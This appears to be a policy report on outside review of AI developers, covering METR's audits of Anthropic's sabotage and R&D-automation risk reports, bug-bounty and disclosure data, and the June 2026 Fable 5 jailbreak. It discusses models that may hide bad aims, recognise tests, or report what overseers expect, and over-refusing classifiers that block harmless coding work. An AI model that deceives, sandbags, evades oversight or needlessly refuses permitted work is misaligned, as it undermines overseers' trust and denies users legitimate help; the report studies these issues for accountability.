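METR thought the 2025 redactions were small, clearly marked and reasonable. The hidden passages mostly dealt with how Anthropic filters data and trains its models, which competitors might copy. But METR asked Anthropic to summarise some hidden evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic agreed to say publicly that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power. The estimate stayed private, so readers learned what kind of evidence METR had seen but could not check it.

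METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, applied the same criteria to a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would harm Anthropic somewhat and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. METR did not review Anthropic's choice of what to leave out of the report altogether and share only in private messages.

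### Agreements, objections and revisions

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about both sets of models, judging the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 to be low and the risk from Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". Most of its objections were to Anthropic's reasoning. In 2025, for instance, METR thought it unlikely but possible that Opus 4 had learned to act on bad aims almost by instinct, without any sign of them in its written reasoning. It thought Anthropic had been too confident that its tests would detect this.

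The number of significant issues fell from six in an earlier draft of the 2025 review to three in the published version, and the number of minor issues fell from 17 to nine. Anthropic probably dealt with more issues than these drops suggest, because some of those in the published version were new.

The 2026 revisions are easier to follow because METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report and advised readers to start with the original. METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February and received a revised report six days later. It then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of the revisions. Both significant issues concerned how Anthropic had argued its case. METR had wanted clearer statements of which abilities a model would need for sabotage and a better account of how bad aims might arise.

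Several objections in METR's updated review would have taken new experiments to answer. METR still thought that models might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them, and that nobody had measured how well Opus 4.6 could reason without writing its reasoning down. A company can clarify a report in six days but can hardly run new experiments in that time, so the number of resolved issues is a better measure of improvement in the writing than in the evidence.

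Anthropic settled other objections with private answers, which did not always favour the company. It told METR that one of its tests of covert behaviour had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 had probably performed worse on it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to misbehave unnoticed, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors. METR made the problem public by describing the exchange in its review.

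One of METR's most telling criticisms concerned a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 participants thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after someone at the company followed up with them. METR could not tell whether the follow-up had cleared up a misunderstanding or pressured them.

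Even without that problem, 16 people are too few to settle much. If they were a random sample of staff and all 16 sincerely said no, up to about 17% of staff could still disagree, since a sample of 16 would miss everyone in a group that size about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.17)^16). Any careful reader could have made the comparison behind METR's objection without private access, because Anthropic had published the original answers in its system card, a long document about the model's tests.

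In May 2026 METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. METR said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had again relied on an internal survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from after the model's release, such as METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

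METR's verdict on sabotage by Opus 4.6 had likewise depended partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. That is good evidence about whether a model has turned out to be safe, but it can't inform the decision to release the model, because the company gets it only by taking the risk of releasing it.

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk assessment in each of these reviews. Anthropic may have been right each time, and METR's criticism in May shows that its agreement was not automatic. But nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that a model was dangerous. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the March review but did not use it, and METR says it reworded only one minor point to protect confidential information. METR said then that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions.

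### What Anthropic withheld in November

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff roughly the same access as its own employees. Akinai's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Like Access* (2026, in Japanese) reports that six people received company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

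METR had already been at Anthropic since August, studying how quickly the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI.

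METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. One published estimate, based on a combined index of test scores, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The public could see little of the evidence behind the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators say that Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the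 important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help competitors speed up theirs, which would worry people who already think AI is advancing too fast. Anthropic would also lose its commercial lead, so it would make much the same redactions if it cared only about profit. The public has to rely on METR's judgement here far more than it did in 2025, when METR considered only a few redacted details important to its assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also noted little redacted material that mattered to its conclusions.

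METR's independence is therefore especially important. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though companies give it free use of their models. METR disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also said that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also kept some control over the scope. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

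Private access did reveal one misleading statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement may have been literally true, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower figure.

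METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, about three months after the report.

| Published | Subject | METR's conclusion | What the public could not see |
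|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low risk | Small passages, reasonably withheld in METR's view |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible risk | Five passages with little influence on METR's view |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | Very low risk, but the report did not establish it | Internal evidence that the report only summarised |
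| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Low risk, but a warning threshold may have been crossed | Redactions that METR described where they mattered |
| November 2026 | Speed of progress at Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that private review cannot produce good safety standards. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because people broadly agree on how accounts should be kept. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk that people will lose control of an AI system, and companies rarely make claims exact enough for an auditor to confirm or reject. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence to argue about what it means. This is a good objection to relying on private review alone, but METR's checklist and its work on the August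 report show that private review still catches things that public readers cannot.

Published reports can also be informative without an evaluator. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report's 186-page public version from August, Zvi Mowshowitz found almost all of the material new and some of it alarming. He had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind, on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

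Anthropic revised its reports after METR's reviews, and DeepMind does not appear to have revised its safety case. Timing may explain the difference as much as METR's private access does. Anthropic asked METR to comment on drafts or recent reports while staff were still available to revise them. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case chose its own subject and finished long after the model's release. DeepMind could get much of the same benefit by publishing a draft safety case and inviting comments before it decides on a release.

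### Open calls for comment

Developers and research groups sometimes ask the public for ideas. An early example is the Alignment Research Center's contest on eliciting latent knowledge, held in early 2022. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief replaces the diamond with a picture of it, so the cameras still show a diamond. The system may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to report what a person watching the cameras would believe. The center wanted a training method that would make such a system report the information it had.

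The Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for methods of training an AI system to answer questions truthfully. A proposal qualified if the center's researchers could not immediately find a counterexample, meaning a situation in which the training appeared to work but the system still told people what they expected to hear. Contestants did not need access to a model, because both the proposals and the counterexamples were arguments.

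The center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. The organisers said that several entries contained ideas or counterexamples new to them, but that most explored approaches they had already considered. Entrants also converged on similar ideas more than the organisers had expected. The organisers published the main types of proposal with a counterexample to each, so that later researchers could avoid repeating them.

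In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world compared possible answers to difficult requests. OpenAI checked their preferences against its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. It changed the document in response to some of the disagreements, decided against other changes and released the survey data.

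This is one of the few documented cases of public comment changing a developer's safety rules, but in Bovens's terms it was consultation rather than accountability. OpenAI chose the questions, and a survey of preferences is unlikely to uncover a technical flaw.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, the document that describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. It had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments, and said it would keep revising the text. There appears to be no public record of which comments led to which changes, so commenters can't tell whether anyone read or accepted their suggestions. Developers also invite comments on narrower documents, such as a draft scale for rating jailbreaks by severity.

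Developers could improve the process with little effort by keeping a public log of their responses to comments. For each substantive comment or group of similar comments, the developer would state whether it had made a change and explain the decision in a sentence or two. METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 already do something similar by listing the objections that the company's revisions resolved.

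### Criticism of small projects

Independent developers often post designs on forums and ask for criticism, but nobody appears to have measured how often they receive substantive criticism. *Verok V6*, the containment scheme that drew no replies, is only one example, and people probably remember the designs that attracted discussion. Counting votes or comments would not measure this, because a single reply may contain a fatal objection that ten encouraging replies lack.

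A researcher could estimate without much difficulty how often public review identifies flaws in safety designs and how often authors respond. Two people could independently read every post from one year that presented a safety design and asked for criticism, then record whether any reply named a specific way the design could fail and whether the author answered or changed the design. Even 200 posts would give a useful first estimate.

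The DeepMind review suggests how small developers could make their safety claims easier to criticize. Several of the problems it found were missing definitions, which a developer can supply without a laboratory or a budget. A developer proposing a containment scheme could state in one page what the system includes, where people would use it, what harm the scheme should prevent and what result would prove the claim wrong. The developer could then ask readers for one example of that harm happening without any of the steps the scheme is supposed to block. The reviewers used CrowdStrike as this kind of example against DeepMind, without access to Gemini.

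## Whether reported flaws get fixed

Anthropic could answer some of METR's objections by rewriting a passage. But when an outsider reports a flaw in a product that people already use, the developer has to change the product, and attackers may find the same flaw in the meantime. Since the early 2000s, software researchers have measured how long such repairs take. There are far fewer figures for AI models. The best-documented repair, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, followed an unusual intervention by the US government.

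### Publicity, deadlines and patch speed

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether vendors patch faster once a flaw is public. They used records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and from the security website SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. For example, if a vendor has a 1% daily chance of patching a secret flaw, it has a 26% chance of patching it within 30 days (1 − 0.99^30). If publicity raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the 30-day chance rises to 53%.

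Vendors also patched a flaw faster if it was severe or if CERT had disclosed it. An unknown researcher with a blog therefore probably puts less pressure on a company than a well-known institution does.

Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the same 2001–2003 records and argued that the raw curves didn't fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The statistical model of Arora and colleagues is better evidence, because raw curves mix severe flaws with trivial ones and quick vendors with slow ones. But their result depends on how well the model allows for those differences.

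Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, counted 376 flaws the team reported under this rule between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them (93.4%), declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. The average fix took 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 and 52 days for those reported in 2021.

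Schoen warned that these vendors may act faster for Project Zero than for others because they know it will publish and they trust its reports. The team also chose different targets each year, which could explain some of the improvement. Without a similar group of flaws reported with no deadline, nobody can say how much of the 93% is due to the deadline.

Releasing a patch to users often takes longer than writing it. Chrome's developers took an average of 5.3 days to put a patch in the browser's public code and another 24.6 days to release it. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, the figures were 11.6 and 61.1 days. During those two months, an attacker could read the patch and work out the flaw while most users were still exposed.

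A deadline can also encourage hasty work. Tim Willis of Project Zero complained that vendors were too often "papering over the cracks" instead of addressing the root cause or checking for variants (SoftwareReviews, *Project Zero Extends Its Vulnerability Disclosure Agreement to 90 Days*). At the time, the team published details of a flaw as soon as the vendor released a patch. Under the policy in Willis (2020), it waited until day 90 even if the patch came early, which gave the vendor time to improve it. Google Project Zero's current *90+30 policy* gives users 30 days to install a patch that meets the deadline, and gives vendors seven days instead of 90 to fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

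Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has announced each report within about a week. Each announcement names the vendor and product and gives the reporting date and deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). By 3 November, the team's *Reporting Transparency* page for 2026 listed 57 closed reports, which had taken an average of 48 days to close. That average understates how long fixes take because it leaves out the flaws that vendors still haven't fixed. A fairer count includes only the 46 reports that were at least 90 days old. Vendors had closed 37 of these on time and three up to 11 days late, and six were still open.

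Five of those six flaws were in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones, and three had been open since March. In Google Project Zero's *2025 Reporting Transparency* list, three flaws in a video component of Pixel phones took about 200 days each to fix. Google's researchers are therefore publishing evidence that Google misses their deadline, in a form that barely helps attackers. The lists also have a column for the first user's device known to have received the fix, but in 2026 the team could fill it in for only 11 of the 57 closed reports.

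### What bounties buy

Bounties also lead to fixes, at a modest cost. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined three years of the Chrome and Firefox bounty programmes.

| Programme | Cost over three years | Bounties paid | Average cost per bounty | Share of patched flaws found through the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $580,000 | 501 | $1,160 | 28% |
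| Firefox | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 | 24% |

The last column counts flaws that the developers had patched, so the money bought fixes. Each programme cost less than $200,000 a year, which Finifter and colleagues thought compared well with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers. Most people who earned a reward earned only one, so a company has to keep attracting new people to look for flaws.

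Finding flaws gets harder as a bug bounty programme ages. Maillart and colleagues' *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) cites an old result in software engineering that the time needed to make a program reliable is inversely proportional to the failure rate you will accept, so halving the rate takes twice as long. A bug hunter's chance of finding another flaw falls quickly, which gives her a strong incentive to move to a newly launched programme where the easy flaws remain. AI developers release new models every few months, which should keep hunters interested but may also mean that few of them reach the difficult flaws.

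The number of bounties is also a poor measure of how much harm they prevented. Atefi and colleagues point out that this depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw first. If an attacker could get the same result from another product, fixing the first may achieve very little. The question came up in June 2026, when the US government acted on a report about Fable 5.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

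On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in the month before the launch the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. It also set Fable's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

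Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed the matter with US officials.

On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Tom's Hardware reported that the ban included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

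Anthropic complied but objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that no leading developer could release a model if officials recalled models for flaws of this kind. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. White House adviser David Sacks said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would then return to general release.

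Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that Amazon's method had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable's classifiers were blocking as a precaution. Katie Moussouris, a security expert known for her work on bug bounties, also thought the report showed ordinary defensive work.

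Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

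In this unusual case, an outsider's report had serious consequences for a developer, and a repair followed within weeks. But few outsiders have a chief executive who can take their findings to the government. Anthropic also had to respond to a decision even though the government had not given it the evidence in writing. In Bovens's model of accountability, the forum must question the developer and pass judgement as well as impose a penalty. Here the penalty came first, and most of the questioning took place afterwards in private.

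### Whether the repair made Fable 5 safer

The 99% figure is for the method in Amazon's report, so a slightly different method might still work. Project Zero's experience with hurried patches is a reason to test this. Anthropic could ask people who know the original method, but have not seen the new classifier, to write 50 variants of the method. If the classifier blocked 99% of attempts with the original method but only 30% of those with the variants, the fix would have done little beyond blocking the reported method.

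When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Someone who uses Amazon's method may therefore still get the answer from Opus, unless its own safeguards block the request. If the answer is as harmless as Anthropic believes, passing the request on isn't reckless, but blocking it in Fable did very little for security.

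The new classifier also wrongly stopped more ordinary requests. If one coding request in 10,000 used the reported method and the classifier wrongly stopped an extra 0.5% of ordinary requests, a million requests would include 100 that used the method. The classifier would stop 99 of those and about 5,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 50 harmless requests for each one it was meant to catch. Anthropic has not published the real rates, but it has said it will keep reducing false alarms.

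A better argument for the repair is that a small breach can be a sign of a larger weakness. The government could not be sure in June that the method would unlock only routine work, and a more skilled attacker might have taken it further. Anthropic says that the method did not expose any ability unique to Mythos, and that government testers at CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The public has that judgement only from Anthropic, as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also makes clear. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, CAISI's verdict does little to show how much the new classifier added.

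Some of the other changes may improve safety more than the classifier does. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and to share new safeguards so that others can test them. It also opened a HackerOne channel where security researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. These changes should make it easier for outsiders to report weaknesses.

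### A draft scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was, and they had no common standard for judging it. Anthropic drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

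| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models can do the same | Experts work much faster |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
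| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work | Already public |

Adding the scores gives a level. If the scores work like logarithms, as Anthropic suggests the levels do, adding them multiplies the quantities behind them, because log a + log b = log ab. A jailbreak that doubles an attacker's abilities and works on three times as many targets would then be six times as serious, and a large gain in capability that nobody can exploit would count for little, as it should.

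If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Judges may raise the level the sum produces, for example when a weakness will take a long time to repair, but they may not lower it. That restriction makes it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing result, although the company can still choose low scores to begin with.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated highly, on the assumption that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, since every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for a single old vulnerability, but it is less reassuring when the comparison is with other AI models, because a jailbreak's severity then falls as competitors release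 more dangerous products, even if the jailbroken model has not changed.

Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's report would score at or near zero for capability gain and might rate no higher than CJS-0. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that produces this result. The reasoning is still sound for judging how much danger Fable added, but a government worried about the total danger from all models might want a second measure.

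A technique scores zero on the scale's discoverability axis if it took months of specialist work to find or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and it gets the full score once it is public. A researcher who keeps quiet therefore helps lower the severity rating of her own finding, and with it the pressure to fix the flaw. Project Zero's deadline avoids this because the vendor knows the secrecy will end. When Anthropic announced the scale, it promised to start work at once on the most severe jailbreaks, but it set no date for finishing that work and no deadline for the rest.

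Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft and has invited academics, industry, governments and civil society to email criticism. Email is a poor way to hold a debate because critics can't see each other's objections or the company's replies. A public log of comments and responses would solve this.

### The cost of sorting reports

Every channel that accepts reports has to deal with bad ones. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. At the end of January 2026, after a flood of poor submissions, many of them written with AI, he ended the project's bounty. It still accepts reports but no longer pays for them. By his account, more than 15% of submissions had once described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, so his small team had to read more than 20 reports for each real flaw.

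Sorting through flaw reports was a burden before AI-written ones arrived. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review* (2024) surveyed and interviewed maintainers who had dealt with bounty reports. Their biggest difficulties included pressure to review reports and bounty hunters who cared mainly about money. Many maintainers are unpaid, and refuting false reports leaves them less time to fix real flaws.

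AI makes it harder for companies to pick out reports of real flaws, because a plausible report now takes almost no effort to write. Suppose someone submits AI-written guesses that each have a one in 1,000 chance of winning $30,000. Each guess earns $30 on average, so she gains by sending as many as she can. The company has to read about 1,000 reports to find one real flaw. A higher bounty makes guessing more profitable, unless the company also rewards quality or shuts out people who waste its time.

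Unlike curl, OpenAI has increased its rewards for reporting flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports that it raised its top security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. In November 2026, according to Pogorelec, it more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoint of its rewards for medium, high and critical findings. OpenAI now pays a multiple of the basic bounty for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows engineers when an attacker could exploit it. A loyalty scheme pays larger bonuses to researchers in its higher tiers, which gives them a reputation worth protecting.

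OpenAI's engineers also use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes. In November, OpenAI announced a joint exercise in which researchers from the security company Cathedral would use the models to attack its systems. Automated checking works well for reports that a computer can reproduce, but it helps less with a claim that a chatbot encourages dangerous ideas, because somebody has to judge how bad the answer is.

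A one-person project has neither the staff nor the money to follow OpenAI's example. Even Sean's minimum bounty of $5,000 for defeating a hardware safety device would be worth an average of $5 to someone with a one in 1,000 chance of winning it. A small developer could require each report to include a demonstration that runs in a few minutes, and close the rest unread. That would exclude some good arguments from people who can't build a demonstration, so it would make sense to take such arguments in a public forum, where other readers can help sort them.

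### Why a model is harder to repair than a program

Suppose a banking program lets customers exceed their limit because a programmer typed the wrong symbol. Another programmer corrects the line and adds a test that tries to exceed the limit. The test gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, and it fails if someone later reintroduces the bug.

A language model has no single line of code to correct. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and the ones that produce a bad answer also help to produce good ones. A developer can train the model further, add or retrain a classifier, or restrict who may use it. Each of these may make the failure rarer but may also make the model less useful, as the new classifier did for Fable's users. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

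Checking the repair takes more work too. If a jailbreak used to succeed on one attempt in ten, one failed attempt after the repair is very little evidence that the repair worked. By the calculation used for the payment agent, testers need about 300 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the jailbreak now succeeds less than 1% of the time. They then have to repeat the test for variants and for the next model. An old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so a new release does not necessarily fix old flaws.

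OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its first bounty programme in 2023. One reason it gave was that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The company sent people to a separate form instead. Its safety bounty of March 2026 covers several kinds of AI failure, such as hijacked agents. OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside the listed categories if the report shows a direct path to harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

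That condition is reasonable for a company that wants to spend its money on flaws it can fix. But a researcher who finds a deep weakness with no known fix is less likely to be paid than one who finds a shallow weakness that is easy to patch. Anthropic's scale is better in this respect because judges can raise the severity of a jailbreak when no quick fix exists.

### Keeping a public record of repairs

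Outsiders can look up how long Apple or Google took to fix a reported software flaw, but they mostly can't do the same for AI models. Developers rarely publish the reports they receive, as Longpre and colleagues found when they designed FLARE-AI. A bounty's total payout and the number of jailbreaks submitted don't show how many of the flaws can still be exploited.

AI developers could easily copy Project Zero's lists by numbering each accepted report and publishing the date it arrived, the product, the severity and the date of the repair. Because repairs to models are seldom complete, they should also publish how often the original method still works, how often variants work, whether the person who reported the flaw has tried the repaired version, and how many more harmless requests the model now refuses. None of this would tell an attacker how to carry out the jailbreak.

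Anthropic has published much of what such an entry for Fable 5 would contain, including who reported the flaw, when the company released the fix and how often the new classifier blocks the reported method. It has not yet published how often variants of that method succeed or how much false alarms have increased.
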